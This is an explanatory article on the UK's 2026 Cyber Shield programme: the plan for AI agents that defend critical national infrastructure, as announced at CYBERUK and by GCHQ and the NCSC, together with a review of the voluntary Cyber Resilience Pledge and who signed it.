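# The UK's national AI cyber shield, announced by Dan Jarvis at CYBERUK in April 2026

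## What was announced in Glasgow in April 2026

The national cyber shield is a British government plan for AI systems that would find weaknesses in the country's most important computer networks and fix them faster than human staff can. Dan Jarvis, then the Security Minister, set out the idea on 22 April 2026 at a conference in Glasgow and asked the leading AI companies to help build it. In July the plan became a programme called Cyber Shield. Jarvis used the same speech to promise £90 million for cyber security and to ask companies to sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge, a set of voluntary commitments, but neither the money nor the pledge is part of the shield.

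CYBERUK is the government's annual conference for people who work on cyber security in industry, universities and the state. The 2026 meeting ran from 21 to 23 April under the theme "The next decade: accelerating our cyber defence", according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026). Its host, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is the UK's technical authority on cyber security. The NCSC publishes free guidance, warns organisations of possible attacks and handles the most serious incidents. It is part of GCHQ, the electronic and cyber-intelligence agency, which works alongside the domestic security service MI5 and the foreign intelligence agency MI6. A newer body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and tests what advanced AI models can do.

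A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker can use. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so they have no patch to offer when an attack comes. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent, or "agentic" system, plans and takes actions through software tools instead of only answering questions.

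Critical national infrastructure covers the systems whose failure would seriously harm the country, such as energy, water, health care, transport and finance. The private sector owns and runs most of it, as Mike Maddison, chief executive of the security company NCC Group, has said (Rowe, *NCSC chief on ‘perfect storm’*). So a government that wants AI to repair critical infrastructure needs access to many networks that it does not run.

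### Mythos and the ministers' letter

About two weeks before the speech, Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model called Claude Mythos. According to *Cyber Security*, a note on the episode by the law firm Wiggin, Anthropic held the model back from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected users, including AISI.

On 15 April Jarvis and Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, responded with an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned in *AI cyber threats* that new models could now do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing the code to exploit them. They reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. AISI also judged that frontier capabilities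 were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the new rate capabilities would grow eightfold in a year, rather than a little under threefold, though the ministers did not explain what exactly was doubling.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, used milder language about AISI's results when it wrote to operators of essential services the following week. It said the evaluation had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, but still called this a clear escalation. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) included AISI's own caveat that its test environments were simpler and easier to break into than real networks with defenders on duty.

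Kendall and Jarvis wrote that businesses should defend themselves against AI-driven attacks with the same measures the government already recommends against ordinary ones. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and to rehearse for a serious incident. They also asked firms to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate showing that an organisation has basic security controls, and to join Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to potential attacks. The three actions in the pledge a week later are nearly the same. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Richard Horne, the chief executive of the NCSC, made a similar appeal for higher baselines in a letter to the Financial Times.

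In their letter to business leaders, the ministers said the government was contributing through AISI, the NCSC and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before Parliament. They also promised a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". They did not mention a national AI defence system, but seven days later one of the two signatories asked the world's leading AI companies to help build one. The idea probably predated the letter, since GCHQ's director said in late May that the agency had worked out its blueprint over "the past few months".

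### Horne's warning

Horne spoke before Jarvis on 22 April. Tabahriti (2026) reported for Reuters, in *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*, that the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the most serious now came mostly "directly or indirectly" from states, including China, Iran and Russia. Ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment, remained the most common threat to most organisations. Horne said that if Britain were in or near a conflict, it would probably face attacks at scale by hacktivists, meaning hackers with a political cause. These attacks could be as disruptive as a major ransomware attack, and victims would not be able to pay to get their systems back.

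Jarvis told the conference that the NCSC had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, more than double the number of the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reported that Horne called the number, four a week, "fairly steady". That rate comes to 208 a year, close to the 204 in the NCSC's last annual review. So the doubling happened before the autumn of 2025, well before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. Since that autumn, on this count at least, the attackers had changed more than the frequency of attacks.

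Horne said frontier AI was "rapidly enabling discovery and exploitation of existing vulnerabilities at scale", and would quickly show where organisations had neglected the basics. Computer Weekly's *Nation states responsible for ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks against UK*, a preview of the speech, gave his examples: suppliers who ship poor code, organisations that patch too slowly or too narrowly, and old systems that nobody has replaced. He was also expected to argue that AI could be a net benefit for defenders.

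techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there’s no excuse* (2026) picks out five themes from Horne's speech, and a national AI defence system is not among them. Horne left that subject to the minister in April, which is a little odd given that the NCSC, which he leads, published the outline of Cyber Shield eleven weeks later.

### What Jarvis said

In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) argued that criminals and hostile states were attacking British companies. He compared the damage from an attack like the one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to that done by hundreds of masked men smashing up dealerships, and concluded that "the cyber security of British business is a matter of national security".

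Jarvis said the government's job was to set the standard, share intelligence and offer support and guidance, but that no government could substitute for the decisions that each business has to make. He said basic cyber hygiene was the least that anyone should expect of a serious organisation.

Jarvis announced £90 million to strengthen cyber resilience, including "practical, targeted support" for small and medium-sized businesses and further work in "priority areas". He also said the government was asking every major organisation to sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge, due to launch in the summer. Signatories would make cyber security a board responsibility, join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers. The government would list them online as examples of good practice. The National Cyber Action Plan, also due in the summer, would contain the details.

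Jarvis turned to AI only after this. He said machines were finding vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than human teams could patch them, and cited as proof the thousands of zero-days Mythos had found across major operating systems. Neither government nor industry could close that gap alone, he said. The government had classified intelligence and a picture of the threat built over decades, while companies had engineering talent and could move at market speed. Jarvis did not say how much of that intelligence participating companies would see.

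Jarvis then called the defensive tools AI companies were already selling "highly valuable" for most businesses, but said the country would not secure its critical national infrastructure "simply by purchasing off-the-shelf vendor solutions". He ruled out relying on commercial products alone, but a system that included commercial models would be consistent with everything he said.

Jarvis wanted a set of "national scale, AI powered cyber defence capabilities" that would protect the most critical networks by "autonomously identifying and addressing vulnerabilities". He did not define "addressing", which could mean installing a patch, cutting a machine off from the network, or sending an engineer a message. For a hospital or a power company, these are very different things to let an AI system do. The word "autonomously" suggests one of the first two, but he did not say whether anybody would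 have to approve a change first.

Jarvis then told the companies that true responsibility went beyond releasing business software. He asked them to work directly with the government to "co-develop AI for national cyber defence", which he called "a generational endeavour". He said the government was laying the groundwork and would set out its formal agenda "in due course".

### Commitments and invitations

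In the passage about AI, Jarvis made a "commitment" that the government would "respond to this changing threat". In the next sentence, he described the national capability as something that "we will need to build". Although he had good reason to sound resolute, he stated only a need for the capability and gave no budget or completion date.

Jarvis also did not claim that any company had agreed to build defences with the state. He named OpenAI and Anthropic, but as companies expanding in Britain (Anthropic was making room for 800 employees), and he mentioned that AISI had tested Mythos and was working with a range of firms on frontier AI. He did not say what law would allow a government system to alter software on somebody else's network.

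The £90 million was a firm commitment, but it was not for the AI shield. According to the UK Government's press release, the money would be spread over three years, an average of £30 million a year, and would go through existing schemes at DSIT and the NCSC. In its May newsletter, DSIT (2026) said the purpose was to help small and medium-sized firms and priority sectors, such as suppliers to the NHS, with basic hygiene and the adoption of recommended standards. The £90 million is better described as new money for existing programmes than as a new fund, which is what Futurescot called it when reporting from the conference. None of these sources mentions any money set aside for AI-powered national defence.

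Jarvis also promised the National Cyber Action Plan for the summer. It was already delayed, as it had been due at CYBERUK itself, according to the trade body techUK. More than 500 businesses and organisations had by then given the government their views on the plan.

The rest of the announcement relied on voluntary cooperation. No company had to sign the pledge, though Baroness Lloyd, the Cyber Security Minister, had written to the chairs and chief executives of over 180 leading businesses urging them to sign. Jarvis offered the AI companies no contract and threatened no penalty if they ignored him. He appealed to their sense of responsibility, and perhaps to their interest in being on good terms with a government that was courting them.

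The government added very little in the days after the speech. In the House of Commons on 23 April, Jarvis repeated the call to AI companies and the £90 million figure, according to the record in Westminster Brief. A written parliamentary question asked whether DSIT had entered into discussions with the AI companies attending CYBERUK. Narayan (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, answered for the department on 29 April that the government "continues to consider a range of options" and engages with many stakeholders. The junior minister added that any formal mechanism for cooperation would have to meet legal, commercial and national security requirements, but did not name any company, confirm that talks had taken place, or say whether the government had settled on a design.

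Jarvis left the post before the plan was complete. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a written answer of 8 June, lists him as Secretary of State for Defence.

### Where the word "shield" came from

The word "shield" does not appear in the published speech or the government's press release, and Reuters, The Record and Futurescot reported the announcement without it. The earliest use appears to be in Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*, published on the day of the speech. Computer Weekly wrote that the planned capability "has been dubbed" the national cyber shield, but did not say by whom. The public record does not show whether an official used the phrase with reporters or a journalist coined it.

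The label spread five weeks later, when GCHQ in effect announced the plan a second time. On 27 May its director, Anne Keast-Butler, gave the agency's first annual lecture at Bletchley Park, its wartime home. The full text is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). The long speech covered Russia, quantum computing, space and alliances, and included one sentence on the plan. Keast-Butler said GCHQ had developed "the blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability", which would build agentic AI into defence at machine speed. Elsewhere she mentioned "new partnerships with frontier AI labs" without naming the labs or tying them to the blueprint. The Stack observed that she gave few details and that GCHQ had not replied to its questions by publication.

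Press reports included details that were not in the lecture. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) described a "national AI cyber shield" that GCHQ hoped to have running within five years, and credited Keast-Butler with revealing it. Greenberg's *GCHQ Announces New National AI Cyber Shield* gave much the same account. AP's *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia* (2026) described a "national cybershield" several years from completion. Neither the word "shield" nor the five-year aim appears in the text of the lecture. GCHQ may have briefed reporters separately, or the outlets may have drawn on a common wire story. The only public timetable for the shield that spring came from news reports, not from a published speech by a minister or official.

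Reporters understandably took May for the beginning. Jarvis had described a need and promised that an agenda would follow, and the headlines from his speech went partly to the £90 million and the pledge. Keast-Butler had a blueprint, drawn up by the agency she ran. A journalist who knew the plan only as a "shield" would also have found almost nothing under that name from April. The Independent's report does not mention Jarvis, and in July SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) still traced the project to Bletchley Park.

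Computer Weekly, which had been the first to print the phrase "national cyber shield", reported in *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* that GCHQ had "confirmed" a plan Jarvis "first announced" in April. April is the better date for the announcement because the plan had recognisably the same purpose on both occasions, which was to use AI to defend the country's critical networks faster than people can. However, the article puts "national cyber shield" in quotation marks next to Jarvis's name, so readers could easily think he had used the phrase.

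The May reports also made the system's purpose less clear. The Independent reported that the agents would "detect and flag" threats, a much narrower role than the finding and fixing Jarvis had talked about. The NCSC's outline of 7 July again included fixing, with agents that would repair vulnerabilities automatically, SecurityWeek reported. The government also adopted the name Cyber Shield for the programme in that outline.

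## The government's case for a national system of AI agents

The NCSC explained how the system would work on 7 July 2026, in a blog post by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, and a capability director who signed only as "Harry G.", according to The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*. They argued that attackers using AI were becoming too fast for human defenders, and proposed a national network of defensive AI agents, which they said government could not build alone.

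### Why human teams fall behind

To break into a company's network, an intruder has to learn what equipment the company runs, find a flaw in it, and obtain code that exploits the flaw. Defenders have been able to count on this taking a while. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC wrote in the July post that activities "that once took weeks can now take minutes", which leaves less time to notice and contain an attack.

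These activities are stages of an attack, mainly scouting a target and searching for flaws, and the NCSC did not claim that complete break-ins now take minutes. SecurityWeek reported that the NCSC had "not yet seen fully autonomous attacks" run from start to finish in real systems, though the agency clearly expected them. This part of the case is therefore a forecast, and people still dispute how much AI has changed real attacks.

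Defenders, meanwhile, have a backlog of patches to install. When a supplier publishes a patch, each customer has to work out which machines need it, check that it breaks nothing, schedule downtime, and install it. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws come to light faster than most organisations can fix them, as The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* noted. By November the wave seemed to have arrived. According to a preview of Horne's speech for the launch of the NCSC's annual report, the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A patch protects only the machines on which someone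 installs it. It also helps attackers target the rest, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

In his text, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He blamed old flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and attackers could now find and exploit at enormous scale, and expressly not new AI methods of attack. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. This is a better argument than the one Jarvis made in April, because it would hold even if nobody ever launched a fully autonomous attack. It also supports critics who would rather spend the effort on ordinary patching.

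Jarvis said, "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy." In other words, if an attacker needs only minutes, a defence that waits for a manager's approval will sometimes come too late, so AI has to take some defensive actions without asking. This argument is much stronger for containing an attack than for repairing vulnerabilities. Cutting off an infected machine ten minutes earlier can save a network, while a patch can usually wait a day for testing if something else is protecting the machine in the meantime.

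### Why the system should be national

The case for a national system depends on what separate companies cannot do, however good their AI tools. Speed alone would only justify each company buying its own, which is roughly what Jarvis recommended for the wider economy.

A national system could show that separate attacks belong to one campaign. If the same group breaks into a water company, a hospital and a railway operator in one week, each victim sees only a single odd event. Ministers have already made this argument about the state's own networks. When they presented the Government Cyber Action Plan to Parliament, they said departments had to stop acting alone and become a government that "truly defends as one". That plan covers public bodies and has over £210 million behind it. The much-delayed National Cyber Action Plan is a separate plan for the wider economy. Cyber Shield applies the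 same idea to private operators of critical infrastructure, whom ministers cannot simply instruct.

Jarvis also argues for a division of labour in which government brings secret intelligence and companies bring engineers. The intelligence could be very useful to a system of agents. GCHQ might learn from an intercepted message that a foreign unit is preparing to exploit a particular make of router, and agents across the country could look for that router first. No company could buy that knowledge, and GCHQ does not build frontier models. But the argument works only if the intelligence reaches the agents, and intelligence agencies are reluctant to share it for fear of exposing how they got it.

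A national system also has an economic rationale, though Jarvis and the NCSC did not put it in these terms. A company that finds a flaw in a widely used product protects itself by fixing its own copy. It earns nothing by warning a competitor, and may embarrass itself. Companies therefore give fewer warnings than they should, and this kind of shortfall is a standard reason for a government to organise and pay for a service.

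### Red agents and blue agents

Large organisations already employ "red teams", who attack their employer's systems with permission, and "blue teams", who defend them. Under Cyber Shield, pairs of AI agents would do both jobs. Red agents would look for weaknesses, while blue agents would detect intruders, contain them and repair the damage. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), the agents would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators, and might not need a person to intervene.

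Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* lists agents working under their owners' "control and authority" as one of the NCSC's aims. The owner is the organisation whose network the agent defends, such as a power company or a hospital trust. Jarvis left open in April who would have the right to alter software on a private network. The NCSC's aim partly answers that question, since the owner grants the right and can presumably withhold it.

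The NCSC named six capabilities that the system needs and acknowledged that some require "significant progress in research". The Record described a range from national scanning, which already exists in some form, to fully autonomous fixing, which does not. The state of the other capabilities can only be inferred from the services the NCSC already runs.

### The six capabilities

Reliable and explainable AI is first on the NCSC's list, and the other items depend on it. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes AI that organisations can use confidently on live systems and that the systems' owners will authorise to make significant changes in real time. Networks differ in undocumented ways, and an agent has to behave well on all of them. Engineers also have to be able to see afterwards what the agent changed, what evidence it acted on and how to reverse the change.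 These requirements call for tests on realistic copies of networks, complete logs and firm limits on what an agent can access.

AI agents already do useful security work, but research is still needed before a power company would trust AI to make significant changes on its own. The NCSC said in a later blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a defender who accidentally crashes a machine causes the kind of disruption they are supposed to prevent, while an attacker who does so loses very little.

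Explainability is also hard to reconcile with the argument about secret intelligence. Suppose GCHQ knows an attack on a certain device is coming, and an agent offers to fix the vulnerability. The owner may not have the security clearance to hear why the fix is urgent, and would then have to approve it on trust or refuse.

Federated agents belong to different organisations but cooperate under common rules, much as separate email providers carry one another's messages. Each agent must be able to prove which organisation it belongs to, check that a message came from another trusted agent, and communicate privately. The federation also needs a quick way to expel an agent that an attacker has taken over, because the attacker could use its trusted status to attack other members. Some of the technology exists, such as the digital certificates that computers have used for decades to prove their identity.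 But there is no working federation of defensive agents, and building one will take agreement between organisations as much as research.

Press accounts differ on who would control these agents. Computer Weekly reported that the agents could run national operations on behalf of the UK or work under the authority of individual organisations. ITPro and Infosecurity Magazine instead described national operations under the control of individual organisations. Computer Weekly's version makes more sense, since no single company could sensibly be in charge of scanning the country. If it is right, the state will control some agents and private owners will control others, and the NCSC will have to decide what happens when the state and an owner disagree.

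Vulnerability discovery and mitigation is the closest of the six to what Jarvis asked for in April. Red agents search for flaws and blue agents deal with them, so a small human team can cover many more systems than it could check by hand. Mitigation includes patching, but also switching off a feature, changing a setting, or putting a barrier in front of a machine that has no patch available. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a blog post written with the NCSC, lists this kind of "system hardening" among the ways AI can help defenders.

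To do this, the agents need access to the inside of the network, an accurate inventory of what is on it, and a sensible way to rank the results. Kevin Marriott of the security company Immersive asked, in Computer Weekly's report, whether anyone would act on a large scanner's findings or whether they would "disappear into the abyss". Discovery already works very well. Jarvis said that some of the flaws Mythos found had escaped human experts and automated tools for over two decades. Fully autonomous repair still needs research, and the NCSC intends to start by finding flaws and automate repair later. The slowness of engineers is the reason for building the agents, but the agents will mostly give them more work until the NCSC automates repair.

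With coordinated detection and response, agents at different organisations would share what they detect in real time and use it to contain intruders. A strange login at one company may mean nothing, but the same login at five companies within an hour is probably an attack. To share this information, companies need a common format, a legal basis for passing on the data, and some assurance that a regulator or competitor will not use it against them. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ told several outlets that sharing intelligence in a trusted and usable way would be the "biggest challenge" of the project. The existing Early Warning service covers a small part of this capability, but people have to read its alerts and act on them. Agents that act on one another's alerts across companies would be new.

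National-level scanning is the most mature capability. Automated tools check critical UK IP ranges, the blocks of internet addresses that important organisations use, for flaws visible from outside. Analysts then combine the results to see how exposed the whole country is. The Stack reported in May that the NCSC already scans millions of ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. In *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026), even Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a sharp critic of Cyber Shield, granted that this capability exists. Scanning needs an up-to-date record of which addresses belong to which operator. It also cannot detect the machines behind a company's firewall, where much of the old and fragile equipment sits.

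National-level mitigation means taking one action that protects many people at once. The NCSC's example is automatically blocking domains (web addresses) and networks known to be malicious. If internet providers block a domain that criminals use to control malware, the malware stops receiving commands through it, even at companies that have never heard of the NCSC. This requires good evidence, cooperation from internet providers and a fast way to undo mistakes, because wrongly blocking an innocent business could cut it off from most of its customers. Such blocking already happens, but the wider automation is new and looks more like an engineering job than a research problem.

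### An invented example: a flaw at a water company

In this invented example, engineers at Fenmouth Water use a device called a gateway to access the controls of pumping stations from home. The gateway has an undiscovered flaw that makes it accept a certain malformed login request without checking the password. Some of the consents below follow from the NCSC's principle of owner control, and the others are reasonable guesses at how the system would have to work.

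1. At two in the morning, Fenmouth's red agent tries the malformed request on the gateway and gets in. It stops there and records exactly what it did. Fenmouth must have agreed in advance to let the agent probe this device, since access without permission would probably be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The company (or its regulator) may have put the water treatment controls off limits.

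2. Two minutes later, Fenmouth's blue agent restricts the gateway so that it accepts connections only from a list of known laptops. It can do so at once if the company has given standing permission for this kind of change. Otherwise it has to wake the duty engineer, who might refuse, perhaps because a contractor who is not on the list is nursing a faulty pump that night.

3. The agent drafts a report for the gateway's manufacturer and the NCSC. Fenmouth must consent to send it. The manufacturer then has to write a patch, because nobody else can properly repair its code.

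4. The NCSC scans critical address ranges and finds the same gateway at sixty other organisations. It does not need their consent if the scan reads only what the device displays to any visitor. Testing whether the flaw works on their gateways would need permission from each of them.

5. The NCSC's agents send a warning to the agents of those sixty organisations, without Fenmouth's name. Fenmouth has to agree to the release of the technical details. Each recipient decides whether its own blue agent should apply the same restriction, and a hospital may decline because its radiologists read scans from home through the gateway.

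6. On the fourth day, an agent at a rail company notices somebody trying the malformed request and traces the attempt to a particular domain. With the rail company's consent, the evidence goes to the NCSC, which adds the domain to a national blocking list. Internet providers that have agreed to use the list block it for their customers.

7. On the ninth day the manufacturer releases a patch. Fenmouth's blue agent tests it on a copy of the gateway and asks to install it. The operations manager must approve the time, because the restart will cut off remote control of the pumps for ten minutes. Afterwards the red agent tries the malformed request again, and it fails.

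In this scenario the patch takes nine days, and Cyber Shield does little to shorten that because the manufacturer, which may not be British, has to produce it. The benefit comes from the temporary restriction, which closes the hole at Fenmouth within minutes and at most of the other sixty organisations the same day. Acting this quickly depends on permissions that companies gave in advance. If most owners insist on approving every change, the agents will spend much of the night waiting for approval.

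### How it differs from Active Cyber Defence

The NCSC already runs a set of largely automated services, including Early Warning, under the name Active Cyber Defence. Another, Protective DNS, stops public bodies' computers from connecting to known malicious domains, and a takedown service gets fraudulent websites removed. Through Share and Defend, the NCSC passes its lists of malicious domains to internet providers and other companies, which block them for their customers. It also runs honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers so that defenders can study them.

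Haigh presented Cyber Shield as the future of "active cyber defence in the AI era", so he evidently sees it as a continuation of this work. The think tank RUSI (2025) noted that the NCSC's previous annual review described the agency as "exploring a second phase" of Active Cyber Defence. That second phase may well have become Cyber Shield.

Share and Defend already does some of what Cyber Shield would do. The NCSC identifies dangerous domains and companies block them, without customers having to do anything. In the Fenmouth case, Share and Defend could do the blocking on day four more or less as it stands. But it could not find the flaw in the gateway, because it works from lists of sites already found to be malicious, and it could not change a setting inside Fenmouth's network. The existing services mostly act on the public internet or send a message to a person, and leave the company to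 decide what happens behind its firewall. Cyber Shield would place agents behind the firewall and let them act there.

Under Share and Defend, the NCSC gathers intelligence and distributes it. Federated agents could instead send a rail company's discovery directly to a water company, perhaps without anyone at the NCSC handling it. That would be much faster, but analysts would lose a chance to spot a false alarm before sixty organisations act on it.

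### From GCHQ's blueprint to the Annual Review

Keast-Butler had introduced some of the reasoning for the July design in her Bletchley Park lecture on 27 May. According to the text in ThePrint, she said frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technology that society uses every day, and that Britain and its allies had a "narrowing window" in which to stay ahead. GCHQ could draw on decades of machine learning work, she said, and was already building frontier AI into its operations to translate foreign languages and search large amounts of data. She closed by urging people to go as fast as they could "but with our eyes wide open". She gave no advice on how to balance speed and caution, which anyone designing agents for a water company would have to do.

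She also said GCHQ had already developed the blueprint. Six weeks later, however, the NCSC was inviting universities, infrastructure operators, AI companies and security firms to help develop it, according to The Record. So the May blueprint was probably closer to a statement of aims than an engineering design.

Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* and other outlets reported a five-year aim in May, which would have the system running by about the middle of 2031. The NCSC attached no timetable to the July design. The five-year aim contrasts oddly with a June alert from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance wrote of how soon AI would transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

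The NCSC called its order of work "test, iterate, scale". It would begin with the people who defend networks in government and critical sectors, and try out new capabilities where they would have the greatest and quickest effect. It then hoped to move to "commercially-scalable solutions", meaning products that companies could sell to many customers. This is consistent with Jarvis's insistence in April that off-the-shelf products would not secure critical infrastructure, because the government wants to develop the technology with its partners first and let them sell it afterwards. Haigh named economic growth as one of the benefits. The plan depends on the companies expecting enough customers to make the early work worthwhile.

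The order of work also affects who gets protection and when. In May, Computer Weekly wrote that the shield would cover critical national infrastructure. The Independent added airlines, telecoms firms and "other major companies", and wrote that the system aimed to make attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover much less likely. Ministers mention that attack most often, but the first stage of Cyber Shield would probably not have stopped it. Carmakers are not usually part of critical national infrastructure, so under the July plan they would probably have to wait for the commercial products.

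There has been little visible progress since July. The NCSC's Annual Review 2026, published on 3 November, includes a chapter on the programme under the heading of the future of cyber defence. That chapter, *Cyber Shield* (2026), describes it in one line as "the UK's programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response". The line does not mention finding or fixing flaws, which was the core of what Jarvis asked for, although "response" may include fixing them. A one-sentence summary is limited evidence of the programme's scope. The review covers the year to 31 August 2026, which ended less than eight weeks after the July post, so it could hardly have reported results from live networks. The chapter's title refers to "building" an "ecosystem", which fits a programme still looking for partners.

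The NCSC has also added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, which sets out questions it would like researchers to work on.

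## The Cyber Resilience Pledge and the choice between promises and law

Retailers, carmakers and most other companies will have to wait for Cyber Shield. In the meantime, the government has offered them the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which ministers launched on 7 July 2026, the day the NCSC published its outline of the shield. Signatories promise to take some ordinary security measures, none of which involves AI. Parliament is close to passing a cyber security law, but it will apply only to certain essential and digital services, and regulators will probably not enforce it until 2028.

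### What signatories promise

A company joins when its chair or chief executive signs the UK government's short *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026), which adds detail to the three actions Jarvis listed in April.

Making security a board responsibility means carrying out every action in the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, a government code for directors. The code covers risk management, strategy, staff, incident planning, and oversight. Every board member must also take the NCSC's governance training within three months and repeat it every year. A security team may know that a system is dangerously old, but the board decides whether to pay to replace it. Directors who have taken the training will find it harder to claim afterwards that they did not understand the risk.

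According to the UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Information Pack* (2026), a company that already follows another standard, such as ISO 27001, can sign the pledge and use a free mapping tool to look for gaps. Boards based abroad can take comparable training in their own countries.

Through Early Warning, the NCSC compares the internet addresses and domain names a company registers with reports of malicious activity from public, commercial and private sources. If a computer at one of those addresses has been contacting a server that criminals use to control malware, the company gets an alert. Registration takes about five minutes and is open only to UK organisations. The service cannot detect an intruder who has left no trace in the NCSC's data. The registrations could also supply some of the address records that Cyber Shield's national scanning needs, though the government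 does not give this as a reason to sign the pledge.

For the supply chain, a signatory registers within two months for the Supplier Check Tool, which shows whether suppliers hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. The tool belongs to IASME, the company that runs Cyber Essentials for the NCSC. The signatory then audits its entire supply chain and presents the results to its board, which decides which suppliers must get a certificate.

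The board has a lot of discretion in that decision. The heading in the declaration is "Require Cyber Essentials across supply chains", but the text under it only commits companies to a "risk-based approach". A board may exempt suppliers if the exemption fits the company's risk appetite and the board gets adequate assurance another way.

A supermarket with 3,000 suppliers might find that 200 of them hold certificates. The board might require one from the contractor that monitors the fridges remotely, since an intruder could use the contractor's laptop to get into the shops' network. It might exempt the flower growers, who only send invoices. Even if the board exempted nearly every supplier, it would arguably keep its promise, as long as it had discussed the matter and found some other form of assurance.

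Signatories do not have to hold Cyber Essentials themselves, so they can demand a certificate from suppliers that they do not have. In the UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security* (2025), ministers first asked companies to take these actions and also told them to put the scheme's technical controls on their own systems. The pledge leaves out the technical controls and only encourages signatories to get certified. The government explains in the information pack that it wants to concentrate on suppliers.

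### Deadlines and checks

For a company that signed on the day of the launch, the timetable in the information pack works out as follows.

| Date | What the company should have done | What the government plans to check |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | Registered for Early Warning | Whether it registered |
| 7 September 2026 | Published the declaration on its website and registered for the Supplier Check Tool | Both |
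| 7 October 2026 | Put all board members through the training | Whether they took it |
| 7 July 2027 | Published a first annual update on its progress | Whether the update exists |
| No date | Implemented the whole governance code, audited the supply chain and decided which suppliers need certificates | No separate check |

The actions with deadlines are mostly easy. A company can register for two services and post a page on its website in an afternoon. The actions likely to change how a company runs, such as the audit and the board's response to it, have no deadline. Outsiders will learn about them only from the annual update, which the company writes itself.

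The UK government says the pledge has "no formal assurance mechanism". Officials can check records to verify that a company has registered for Early Warning and the Supplier Check Tool. They also plan to confirm that directors took the training, but the pack does not explain how. A company that fails to carry out an action faces no fine, but it promises to tell the government promptly why. In "some instances" it might then withdraw, or the government might remove it from the public list.

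By early December 2026 a launch signatory should have met every dated commitment except the annual update. The figures ministers have given since July are counts of signatures, which reveal little about what companies have done. The published declarations reveal little either. Mott MacDonald's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge*, for example, reproduces the government's wording with the engineering firm's name filled in. Useful public evidence should start to appear in the summer of 2027.

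### Who has signed

The campaign began on 13 October 2025, when ministers wrote to leading companies, including all of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock market. The signatories included Kendall, Jarvis, Horne and Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor. They noted that more than 90% of company boards recognised cyber security as a critical priority, but only 14% of UK businesses assessed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. The two figures may not cover the same companies, since most UK businesses are very small and have no real board. Baroness Lloyd's roughly 180 letters followed in April 2026.

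The response was modest. The government announced more than 60 signatories at the launch in Downing Street, and The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* reported 70. Fewer than 15 were FTSE 350 companies, about 4% of those that had received a personal letter from ministers some nine months earlier.

Another 20 were "strategic suppliers", companies that deliver critical services to the state. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*, the government had invited all 39 of its strategic suppliers to sign as part of a separate Cyber Charter, so almost half had not signed. DSIT did not answer when The Record asked whether refusing could hurt a supplier's chances of winning contracts. If it could, only about 50 of the founding signatories signed entirely voluntarily.

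Marks & Spencer, which lost hundreds of millions of pounds to a cyberattack in 2025, signed the pledge. The outsourcing company Capita also signed, despite its own data breaches and a large fine. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) listed the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover among the notable absentees.

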